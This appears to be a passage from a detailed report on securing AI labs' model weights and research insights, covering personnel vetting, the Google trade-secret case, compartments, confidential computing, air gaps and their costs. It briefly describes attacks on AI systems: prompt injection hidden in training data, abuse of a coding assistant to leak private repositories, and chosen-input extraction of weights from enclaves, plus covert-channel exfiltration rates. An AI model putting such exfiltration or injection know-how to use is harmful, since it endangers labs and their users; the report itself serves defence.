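| To spare innocent staff | 2 | 8 | 39 |

Spies are equally rare in both examples, but the sensitive polygraph setting flags 200 innocent people for every spy it catches, compared with 125 for the invented test. Even the 200 figure is optimistic, because it assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that the test rates a random spy as more suspicious than a random innocent person 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraph screening was very unlikely to do so well. All 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and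 the only field study that directly addressed screening job applicants was flawed. Training may also help people beat the test, which makes it least reliable against agents planted by an intelligence service.

The main problem is that spies are rare. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty. But the National Research Council counted only one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. At that rate, the sensitive setting would flag about 20,000 innocent people per spy. Counting uncaught spies would lower that number, but even with ten times as many spies it would be about 2,000.

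The committee saw some value in polygraphs as a deterrent, because people who believe in the test may confess or never apply. But it concluded that the test was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The same arithmetic applies to any method of similar accuracy, including software that scores employees' behaviour.

### What access limits add

In medicine, a positive screening result usually leads to a more accurate test. The committee found no such test to follow the polygraph, so a lab has to investigate each flagged person, and the investigation may find no evidence against a careful spy.

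The next table uses invented figures. It assumes that each hostile insider with access has a 5% chance per year of stealing weights worth $100 million, and that investigations expose a quarter of the hostile insiders the test flags. Testing costs $1,000 per person, and each investigation costs $4,000. One in twenty innocent people who are flagged resigns, and replacing each costs $300,000.

| Who has access and takes the test | Yearly risk before testing | Reduction from testing | Yearly cost | Protection per dollar |
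| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 2,000 staff | 10% | 2 points | $5.8 million | 0.3 |
| 100 staff, hostile insiders no more common than elsewhere | 0.5% | 0.1 points | $290,000 | 0.3 |
| 100 staff, hostile insiders five times as common | 2.5% | 0.5 points | $290,000 | 1.7 |

Restricting access removes most of the risk before anyone is tested. Testing a smaller group is cheaper, but if hostile people are spread evenly, it also prevents proportionally less theft, so its value per dollar stays the same. That value rises only if hostile people are more common in the smaller group, which seems likely because spies try to get jobs near the secrets and recruiters approach people who already have access. **A lab should restrict access first and then vet only the people who keep it.** Resignations account for more than half of the cost in every row, so the lab should treat a flag as a reason to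 look further, not as a finding of guilt.

### Vetting tests the past

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1979, and continued on and off until his arrest in 2001. A background check in 1976 could not have found espionage that hadn't started, and later checks didn't find it for more than twenty years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite him as an insider who acted for money. They also cite Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba because of her political views, and US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for passing information to China in return for bribes. These cases show that a clearance is no substitute for limiting what each person can access, but they don't show how many spies vetting kept out, since applicants it rejects or deters rarely become public cases.

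An AI lab can buy commercial background checks, which RAND places at its third security level, but it can't grant government clearances, which appear only at the fifth. The fee is probably the smaller part of a check's cost. If a deep check costs $5,000 and takes six months, and a new researcher is half as productive during the wait because the most sensitive work is off limits, the lost productivity costs $92,000 at $200 an hour, about eighteen times the fee.

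Citizenship rules could cost more still. At the fifth level, RAND would limit access to people within a single national clearance system and rule out routine sharing with foreign staff. If 40 of 100 key researchers were foreign nationals, replacing them at $300,000 each would cost $12 million, and some might be irreplaceable. Other researchers may refuse to work under the accompanying limits on travel and remote work. Like the polygraph, a citizenship rule excludes many innocent people for every spy, and it would not have excluded Hanssen or Montes.

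### The theft at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to his personal Google Cloud account. The uploads continued for almost a year and came to more than 1,000 files, according to the indictment as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Meanwhile he was discussing a senior job with one Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either connection. While he was promoting his company in China, an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as if he was at the office.

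Google became suspicious in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload. It took the engineer's laptop on January 4, 2024, the day before he planned to resign, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. On the court record, Ding was an employee who stole for his own business, and it is not proven that a foreign government recruited him.

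The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, however, he called it systematic and brazen. Either way, Ding didn't need an intelligence service's methods to go unnoticed for so long.

A hiring check in 2019 would not have caught him, because the theft began three years later. Monitoring had a better chance, depending on what the software looked for. A thousand files in a year is about 20 a week, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary work by volume alone. Software that learns each employee's habits may come to treat a slow theft as normal. The destination is a much better clue, because few employees have a good reason to send company files to a personal account, though blocking the upload is better still. If ten innocent people a year send files this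 way, along with one of the two hostile insiders in the earlier example, one alert in 11 is real.

Comparing records from different systems could have exposed the borrowed card. At its fourth level, RAND recommends checking building entries against travel and other behaviour, and fitting biometric locks to the most sensitive rooms. But many researchers would resent this much surveillance, so a lab should probably reserve it for the small group with the most access.

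Exit procedures came too late to prevent Ding's theft, since the files had been in his personal account for months. They are still worthwhile because departing employees are an obvious risk. An engineer at the chip company Broadcom took trade secrets before leaving and consulted them while working for a Chinese startup, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Prosecutors quoted by the US Department of Justice said Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car programme for a rival, "took a trade secret on his way out the door". Under a good procedure, the company cancels access the same day, recovers devices and reviews what the person copied in the preceding months.

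The estimates below are for the same lab of 2,000 people and a theft that would cost $100 million. The inputs are assumptions.

| Measure | Assumption | Cost per year | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit procedures | 300 leavers, 5 hours of staff time each at $200 | $300,000 | 0.3 points |
| Insider investigations | 3 investigators at $150,000 | $450,000 | 0.5 points |
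| Deep vetting of the 100 with access | 20 newcomers a year, at $97,000 each including the wait | $1.9 million | 1.9 points |

RAND bases its personnel measures on expert judgement and past cases, so it offers no measured reductions in risk to compare with these costs. Exit procedures and a small investigation team are cheap enough to justify on weak evidence. Deep vetting is harder to justify for a lab that worries mainly about criminals.

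### Secrets that fit in someone's head

Ding's files were tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit that slows the theft of a terabyte would barely have delayed him. Algorithmic insights can leak without any file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define them as the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data. An employee can pass one on in a phone call, or take it to a new job without realising that it is secret.

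These insights are valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain per year. A rival who is a year behind and obtains all of a lab's insights could therefore spend $100 million to get results that would otherwise cost almost $300 million. The rival would still need the chips, data and engineers to use them, so an amateur gains much less from a stolen idea than from stolen weights.

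The study draws on 20 experts, three of whom specialised in human intelligence attacks. It adds six attack routes to the 38 in RAND's report on model weights, including former employees, hidden microphones, glances at a screen, and elicitation (drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation). The experts judged it feasible for even the least capable attackers (OC1) to exploit former employees.

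RAND's main remedy is to divide a lab's secrets into compartments and let each person know only the ones they need. RAND illustrates this with an invented company where one team has found a cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the method depends on the data. The table shows what happens to her request at each of the five levels.

| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What a thief with her account can reach |
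| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The full recipe, from an internal repository | Every team's secrets |
| 2 | A summary, after her manager asks the other team | Her team's work and the summary |
| 3 | A summary without the techniques, sent through a logged channel | The same, but requests to many teams trigger an alert |
| 4 | A similar summary, approved by two people and marked so that a leak can be traced | No other team's files, which have separate encryption keys |
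| 5 | A similar summary, carried by hand between isolated buildings | No digital route to the other team |

Compartments protect against planted and recruited insiders even if the lab never identifies them. Suppose a state must recruit one insider in each of five compartments, and each recruitment has an independent 50% chance of going unnoticed. The state then has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting into all five without exposure. But a thief may need only the compartment that holds the best idea, and the chance of that is still 50%. Much of the protection is also lost if a research director knows what is in all five.

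Compartments slow research. If 300 researchers each lose two hours a week waiting for summaries and approvals, the lab loses $5.5 million a year. Missed ideas could cost far more, because AI researchers often combine findings from several areas. If a lab's own research triples its efficiency each year and compartments slow that progress by a tenth, then after a year the lab needs 12% more computation for the same result (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12). For a lab that spends $1 billion a year on computing, the extra computation costs about $120 million. This estimate is probably too high, since much of a lab's progress comes from published work, but even a tenth of it would exceed the cost of the lost hours.

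RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict measures are burdensome but necessary against strong attackers. They disagreed about whether the secrets are worth the disruption. The answer depends partly on how long a secret stays useful. A trick that competitors will discover within weeks isn't worth a formal compartment, but a training method that could keep a lab ahead for two years may be. A lab can protect a few such methods strictly and cover the rest with the second level's informal need-to-know practice, which adds little burden.

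AI assistants can leak information across these boundaries. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, it may suggest one team's secret method to someone on another team who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use GitHub's Copilot Chat assistant to extract code and passwords from private repositories. An assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and a lab should not train a widely available internal model on documents from its strictest compartments.

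## Hardware-enforced access and confidential computing

A lab that vets its researchers and limits each one's access still has to trust the people who run its servers. Encrypting the weights on disk protects them from someone who steals a drive, but the server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model. Normally an administrator can read that memory, and so can a hacker who has taken over the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

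In confidential computing, a server decrypts the model's weights only into memory that the hardware blocks all other software from accessing, including the operating system. Homomorphic encryption would, in principle, let the server calculate with the weights while they stay encrypted, but it isn't yet practical for large models.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by an AI security company and a developer, describes how to do this for a finished model:

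1. The lab encrypts the weights and keeps the encrypted files in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts a small program in protected memory, known as an enclave. Its only job is to load and run the model.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the enclave's code and signs it with a private key of its own. The signed document, or attestation, also contains a new public key from the enclave.
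4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the lab has approved. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
5. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so only the enclave can recover the weights' key. It decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

If an attacker changes one line of the enclave's code, the fingerprint changes and the key service doesn't send the decryption key. An attacker who copies the encrypted files can't use them unless someone later steals the key or breaks the encryption.

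Confidential computing is easy to confuse with two older technologies that protect less.

| Technology | What it does | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware security module (HSM) | Stores keys in a tamper-resistant device and uses them without releasing them | Take over a server that is allowed to request decryption |
| Secure boot | Lets a machine start only with signed firmware and system software | Break in after startup and read the memory |
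| Confidential computing on the processor | Protects a program or virtual machine in memory and proves which code it runs | Read the weights on an unprotected accelerator |
| Confidential computing on the accelerator | Extends the protection to the chips that do most of the model's calculations | Exploit a flaw in the approved code, or attack the hardware physically |

Secure boot and confidential computing both rely on a hardware root of trust, a small component with built-in keys that all later checks depend on. RAND expects devices with a root of trust at SL1 but confidential computing only at SL4. For SL5, it recommends developing devices that would protect a whole model the way a hardware security module (HSM) protects a key.

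Firmware needs protection because it runs beneath the operating system, where ordinary security software can detect little. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists two such threats, one to the firmware that starts a server and one to the management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely.

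### The people who control the code and the keys

The design is only as secure as the rule that determines when the key service releases the key. If the key service runs in the lab's own cloud account, which is the most convenient place for it, an attacker who takes over the account's administrator login can find the encrypted weights, edit the rule and decrypt the weights without breaching the enclave.

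A lab can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, though it then has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly, both of which are hard. The third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the lab may have to keep one running at all times to hold the key.

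The enclave's code also has to be safe, because attestation proves which code is running but not that it is harmless. An attacker who gets into the system that builds the enclave can add malicious code before the lab approves the fingerprint. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source code separately and compare the results. The lab also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start one with a known flaw, let it receive the key, and then break in through the flaw.

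Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people the lab has to trust. If 100 administrators, including the cloud provider's, can read the servers' memory, the 0.1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier adds up to a total risk of 9.5% a year. If only ten people can change the enclave's code or the key rule, the total falls to 1%, and requiring two of them to approve each change would lower it further.

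That reduction applies only if no unprotected copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Training a model outside protected memory leaves readable weights on the training servers, and backups may contain them too. The lab has to destroy those copies or train the model inside protected memory as well.

### Slowdowns on one chip and on eight

Encrypting the data that moves between chips takes time. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two fairly small models on a single Nvidia H100 accelerator. Confidential mode increased the wait for the first word of an answer by 22% for one model and 28% for the other, and reduced total output by 15% and 17.5%. The paper gives the output losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, confidential speed, which yields the extra capacity a lab would need to make up the loss.

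On the newer B200, results depend far more on the software and the workload. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each test twice on the same server, once with confidential computing and once without.

| Workload | Slowdown |
| --- | --- |
| One chip, standard software | 34–39% |
| One chip, patched software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
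| Four chips, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight chips, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight chips, short answers | About 14% |
| Eight chips, training | 10–13% |

Two separate delays explain these numbers. The first is in sending commands from the processor to the accelerator, where encryption raises the time per command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One popular serving program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling a step's commands removes most of this delay, and in a synthetic test it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The second delay causes the 34–39% losses. It arises because standard software has to wait for each new token to come back from the accelerator, and a patch fixes it.

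The second slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between accelerators, which makes that traffic 10–18% slower. Software can't remove this slowdown, but a lab can reduce the traffic by splitting a model across fewer chips. In one test, four chips delivered 94% of the output of eight, with half the slowdown.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing small performance losses, but their paired tests are well designed and their paper reports unfavorable results too. The H100 losses may be higher partly because of unpatched software. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause, and they ran their tests with secure boot switched off, so they measured the speed of a setup that wasn't fully secured.

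Neither study covers traffic between servers. Confidential mode blocks the direct route between the network and the accelerator's memory, so data has to go through the CPU, which is slower. Frontier labs train models on thousands of chips across many servers, so the 10–13% figure is probably too low for them.

### What a 5% slowdown costs

Suppose a fleet of accelerators costs $1 billion, lasts four years, and needs $50 million a year in electricity and upkeep. The total is then $300 million a year. If confidential computing reduces the fleet's output by 5%, the lab needs 5.3% more chips (1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.053) to do the same work, which costs about $16 million a year.

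| Slowdown | Extra capacity needed | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.0% | $3 million |
| 3% | 3.1% | $9 million |
| 5% | 5.3% | $16 million |
| 17.5% (the larger model on the H100) | 21% | $63 million |
| 39% (unpatched software on the B200) | 64% | $191 million |

A few engineers who maintain the patches could save the lab more than $100 million a year. Ten engineers for the patches, the enclave and the key service would cost $3.7 million a year at the $200 an hour used earlier. Confidential mode also disables the detailed measurements that engineers use to find out why a model runs slowly.

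With a 3% slowdown and ten engineers, the total cost is $13 million a year. Going from 100 trusted administrators to ten people cut the yearly risk of theft by 8.5 percentage points, which is worth $13 million only if a theft would cost the lab more than about $150 million. With a 5% slowdown, that threshold rises to about $230 million. Both thresholds are above the $100 million loss assumed for earlier controls, although a lab with a billion-dollar fleet may well put its loss higher. A lab can also use confidential mode only for its most capable models. If those run on a fifth of the fleet, the 5% slowdown costs $3.2 million a year.

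### Physical attacks for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack on the protected memory of the latest Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to capture data. This requires physical access to the server, but the parts cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Two similar attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

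TEE.fail also defeats attestation for Nvidia's accelerators, because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the attack extracts the keys that sign attestations. This is worse than exposing one server's memory, because a thief with a signing key could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the key service would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights. If the key service accepts any genuine chip, the thief could extract a signing key from a server they bought and might not need access to the lab's servers. A lab should therefore have its key service accept only chips in its inventory.

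AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its design. Intel also considers such attacks out of scope and said TEE.fail did not change its position (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive. At the time, there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

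Excluding physical attacks is a bigger problem for a lab that rents its servers. Part of the appeal of confidential computing is that the lab doesn't have to trust the cloud provider, but the provider's technicians can open the machines, so the lab still has to rely on the provider's guards and locked buildings.

The exclusion was still a gap in March 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial accelerators with what SL5 would require. This draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, calls for tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory. A chip that detects tampering might, for example, erase its data. The draft also calls for accelerators to block the processor's access on their own, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, depends on the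 processor's protection. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows one way to avoid that dependence.

These changes have to be made in the chips, which take years to develop, so labs have to press manufacturers for them while the next chips are being designed. A new connection standard called TDISP will arrive sooner, but it protects the link between a processor and its accelerators and doesn't cover the memory modules that TEE.fail targets.

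### Flaws that need no physical access

Software attacks have also defeated protected memory. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to break the integrity protection of AMD's design. In February 2025, Google reported that a weakness in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, their lowest-level software, let an attacker load a malicious version. Labs therefore need to patch these systems promptly, and the key service should refuse to release keys to machines without the fixes.

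Approved code can also leak the weights if an attacker controls the order in which it runs. A model multiplies its inputs by large tables of weights. An attacker who can choose an input that is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else gets back a single row of the table, and can recover the whole table by repeating this for every position. Each multiplication is a legitimate operation, so checking operations one at a time won't catch the theft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the accelerator's firmware could allow operations only in an approved sequence, or that the lab could combine operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of blocks leaks data. Current commercial accelerators have no built-in defence against combinations of operations that leak data.

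### Which attackers it stops now

In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, feasible in the near term but not ready for production. Since then, it has become practical for serving a model from a single server. Google Cloud offers H100 servers with confidential computing, and a well-tuned server with eight B200s loses about 3% of its speed on long answers. But as of June 2026, the necessary patches were still not standard in the main serving programs, so a lab has to maintain them itself. The case for confidential training at frontier scale is much weaker, because the measurements stop at eight chips.

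Buying chips that support confidential computing doesn't bring a lab to SL4. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary of RAND's requirements, protected memory at SL4 must include defences against physical attacks, which commercial designs leave out.

Confidential computing adds little protection against OC1 and OC2 attackers. They rarely gain control of a production server, and deleting forgotten copies or patching stops them much more cheaply.

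Confidential computing helps most against OC3 attackers. It prevents a criminal gang that takes over a server's operating system from reading the weights, and does the same for a resentful administrator with a valid login. Data-centre technicians could still read them if they had the skill, because the $1,000 of equipment required is well within an OC3 budget.

An OC4 group can still read the weights, but it needs more than a zero-day in the operating system. If it has an 80% chance of taking over the server and an independent 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in the enclave or its hardware, confidential computing cuts its chance of reading the weights from 80% to 24%. The 30% is invented, and the group could also target the build system, the people who control the key rule or a technician with access to the machines. Confidential computing is still a good candidate for one of the four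 independent layers at SL4.

An OC5 operation may be able to tamper with the processor or accelerator before it reaches the data centre. The hardware could then sign a false attestation, which the key service would accept and release the key. Confidential computing therefore protects against such an attacker only to the extent that the lab controls how its chips are made and delivered.

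## Air-gapped and SCIF-grade facilities

Even with confidential computing, the server that holds the weights is still on a network, and a technician with $1,000 of equipment can attack it. An air gap removes the network, and a guarded building keeps most people away from the hardware. The usual American model is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building the government has approved for its most closely held secrets.

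### What isolation consists of

A lab still has to move data and software into an isolated network and results out of it, and people have to maintain the machines. Each measure below closes only some of the routes this gives attackers.

| Measure | Routes it closes | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No network link | Hacking over the internet, remote logins with stolen passwords | Anything that people carry in or out |
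| One-way data diode | Sending stolen data back through a link meant for incoming data | Malicious files among the incoming data |
| Controlled drives and discs | Malware on a stray USB stick, unnoticed copying | Malware that the scanner misses, a dishonest courier |
| Shielding and power filters | Reading stray radio signals or changes in power use | Drives and people |
| Guards, alarms and double doors | Break-ins, planted devices | Anyone with permission to enter |
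| Vetted staff working in pairs | Theft by one insider | Two insiders working together, tampered hardware |

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. In the common optical version, one side has a light source, the other has a sensor, and no fibre runs back. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends may be able to reprogram a firewall but still can't reverse a diode. A lab can point a diode inward to load training data without giving an intruder a way to send anything out, or outward to release results without letting commands in.

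Questions must go in and answers must come out, so serving a model requires data to flow both ways. Two data diodes in opposite directions amount to a two-way connection, because the model links them by turning questions into answers. The lab therefore still needs to cap outgoing data, or an attacker could hide the weights in the answers.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues takes its building rules from the government's rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if they are not. A running server with readable weights in memory is closer to unlocked secrets, so the guards have to be nearby.

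### What the building costs

The most detailed official figures are old. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) prices a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States at a site with a low or medium threat of technical spying. The last column applies the guidance's cost factors for a SCIF that needs radio shielding.

| Cost per square foot, 2012 | Without shielding | With shielding |
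| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary office space | $252 | $252 |
| Extra construction | $202 | $379 |
| Security during construction | $227 | $252 |
| **Total** | **$681** | **$883** |

A SCIF cost 2.7 times as much as an office, or 3.5 times with shielding. Without shielding, security during construction cost more than the stronger building itself. That security includes a team that watches the builders, because someone who hides a microphone in a wall can defeat everything the lab adds later. At a site with the highest threat rating, security would cost another $101 per square foot.

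Recent commercial figures are similar. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, puts the cost at about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average range of $350 to $1,000. Construction prices have risen since 2012, so these similar figures may leave out some costs the Army included, such as the basic building.

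At the scale of a data centre, SCIF-grade construction is cheap compared with the chips. If $1 billion of accelerators need 50,000 square feet and SCIF standards add $1,000 per square foot, the extra $50 million is 5% of the price of the chips. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates that the parts for enclosures, sensors and jammers would cost less than 1% of the price of a cluster. The estimate is based on three weeks of research and assumes an opponent who loses if caught even once, so it is probably too low for protection against spies.

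Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the American government own them and public-private partnerships run them. The estimate doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips and power that any frontier data centre needs. If SCIF standards add only a few percent to the cost, most of the money would go to chips and power.

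### Who approves it, and how long that takes

To get a SCIF accredited, a private lab needs a government sponsor, typically the agency behind its classified contract, and approval before construction starts, according to Adamo Security, a SCIF vendor. The government can refuse to accredit a facility built without approval, even if it meets the standard. For a Navy SCIF, the responsible authority must first confirm that a clear need exists and that no existing SCIF would meet it, according to slides from NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command.

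Foerschler, an engineer writing for a society of military engineers, says only that the time and money needed can vary significantly, so a lab should plan for delays. The $1 billion fleet priced in the last section costs $300 million a year, so each month that installed chips wait for approval would cost about $25 million. According to Area Development, the government was updating its SCIF standard in 2025 for the first time since 2010, probably with stricter shielding rules.

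Under the SL5 draft, a lab's own chief security officer or site security manager can approve the building. This avoids the wait, but Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether such approval provides meaningful assurance. An officer whose employer is losing $25 million a month has a strong reason to overlook a gap in the shielding.

### What it costs to run

The next table gives the estimated cost of a 5,000-square-foot isolated room. The salaries are assumptions, and the estimate excludes the cost of chips and staff vetting.

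| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction | $1,000 per square foot, spread over ten years | $500,000 |
| Guards | Two posts around the clock, 10 people at $100,000 | $1 million |
| Custodians | One pair around the clock, 10 people at $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| **Total** | | **$3 million** |

The custodians are there because the SL5 draft always requires two people with the highest level of vetting in the protected area. A visiting repair technician needs an escort from that group. A lab could save about $1 million a year by having custodians in the room only during working hours, but then nobody could repair a failed server at night.

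Slower work can cost far more than guards. The SL5 draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", separate parts of the isolated network where only tested and signed code may run, so nobody can write and try out code there interactively. Suppose finding a fault takes eight attempts. At half an hour each, an engineer needs four hours. If testing and signing raise that to four hours each, the engineer needs four working days. Leaving a $1 billion training cluster idle for three extra days wastes about $2.5 million, so ten such faults a year would waste $25 million.

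Researchers also lose time. If 300 of them are a quarter less productive, the lab loses about $28 million a year, valuing their time at $200 an hour. The SL5 draft limits this loss by letting researchers run experiments outside the enclaves, on other parts of the isolated network where the rules are looser. The size of the loss depends on how much of their work needs the full weights.

Developers also have to pay to screen incoming data, because a web page or code file can contain instructions meant to mislead a model. The SL5 draft requires them to hold all outside data in a separate staging area while software screens it, and to have people review at least a sample of what the software flags. If the software flagged one in 10,000 documents in a billion-document training set and each review took five minutes, reviewing every flagged document would take about 8,300 hours and cost $1.7 million.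 Some attacks would still get through, because nobody has a detection method that reliably stops skilled attackers.

The largest cost of isolation may be lost sales. Ordinary customers can't reach a model on an isolated network, so a lab that isolates every copy of a model with $1 billion in annual sales loses that revenue. Thiergart and colleagues consider a different case, in which AI does most of the lab's research and the model is worth more inside the lab than on the market. Isolation would then cost the lab much less in lost sales, but delays to research would cost it more.

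### How attackers have crossed air gaps

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, is the best-known attack to cross an air gap. It spread on USB drives and exploited a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files, so its code ran without any action by the user.

Stuxnet is one of 17 publicly known malware frameworks for air-gapped networks counted by the security company ESET (2021). Four of them surfaced in the first half of 2020, and ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and all served espionage. Even Stuxnet collected information about industrial software projects, as SecurityWeek reports.

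With most of these frameworks, the attackers worked remotely, infecting a connected computer and waiting for an employee to plug in a drive and then carry it to the isolated network. Malware there gathered files, and the drive carried them back. In the rarer cases, the attackers seem to have had a collaborator on site. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attackers couldn't send the malware new commands.

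More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on autorun, the Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a drive. A firm can turn autorun off, and Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in shortcut handling over ten years. But an isolated machine gets those patches only if someone carries them in. An air gap can therefore make a network easier to attack by drive, because administrators patch it late and assume nobody can reach it.

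ESET attributes all the frameworks to advanced, targeted groups. This is some evidence that air gaps keep ordinary criminals out, although criminals also have less to gain from isolated networks, because they can't easily extort the owners or sell access. The record is probably incomplete. Security companies find new malware through reports from their customers' machines, and isolated machines send none. One framework used a tool that dates back to at least 2005 but that nobody described publicly until 2014. All 17 frameworks targeted Windows, so they are little help in predicting how an attacker would approach the Linux servers that run most AI models.

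Drives are a much bigger problem for model weights than for most secrets because they can hold so much data. The reduced copy of a one-terabyte model described earlier is 62.5 gigabytes, which fits on a single 64-gigabyte USB stick. A lab should therefore let drives travel inward only, for example by using discs that the isolated machines can't write to, and destroy them afterwards. For the few drives that have to leave, the lab should require two people and a record of the contents.

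### Leaks without a drive

Researchers have also shown in laboratories that a computer can leak data through radio waves, sound or its power supply, but ESET found no confirmed use of such covert channels in a real attack. The rates below come from MIRI's survey, and the times follow from the formula used earlier. The key is an ordinary 256-bit encryption key.

| Covert channel in the laboratory | Rate | Full terabyte | Reduced copy | Encryption key |
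| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software varies the processor's power use | 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 16 years | 0.3 seconds |
| Memory chips emit radio signals through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days | Almost instant |
| Special transmitters send sound through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits per second | 5 days | 8 hours | Almost instant |

Malware can't open the fastest of these channels on its own, because someone would have to attach transmitters to the steel. Guards and inspections are the main defence against that. Malware alone can use the slowest channel, but the model would be obsolete long before the transfer finished.

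Keys and ideas are small enough to leak through even a slow channel. At one kilobit per second, a 20-kilobyte description of a new training method leaks in under three minutes. A leaked key is useful only to a thief who also has the encrypted weights, but the SL5 draft requires labs to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, and a thief who copied a drive holding the weights would need only the key.

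For this reason, shielding protects keys and research ideas more than it protects the weights. The SL5 draft requires shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. It also requires separate power conditioning, because radio shielding doesn't stop signals travelling along power cables. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reports that ordinary data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of this kind of protection outside classified sites. A lab on a limited budget should control removable drives first, since every documented crossing of an air gap used one.

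### Three designs for AI data centres

Between March and August 2026, the SL5 Task Force, NIST and RAND each published work on secure AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers only inference (running finished models). In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson analyse threats to AI data centres in general.

| | SL5 draft | NIST draft | RAND's inference centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
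| Purpose | Development, training and internal use | Computing in any AI data centre | Running finished models |
| Links to the outside | None; incoming data goes through staging | An access zone that can face the internet | Limited, through one-way diodes |
| Building and staff | SCIF rules and five levels of vetting | Left to a separate project | Restricted physical access |
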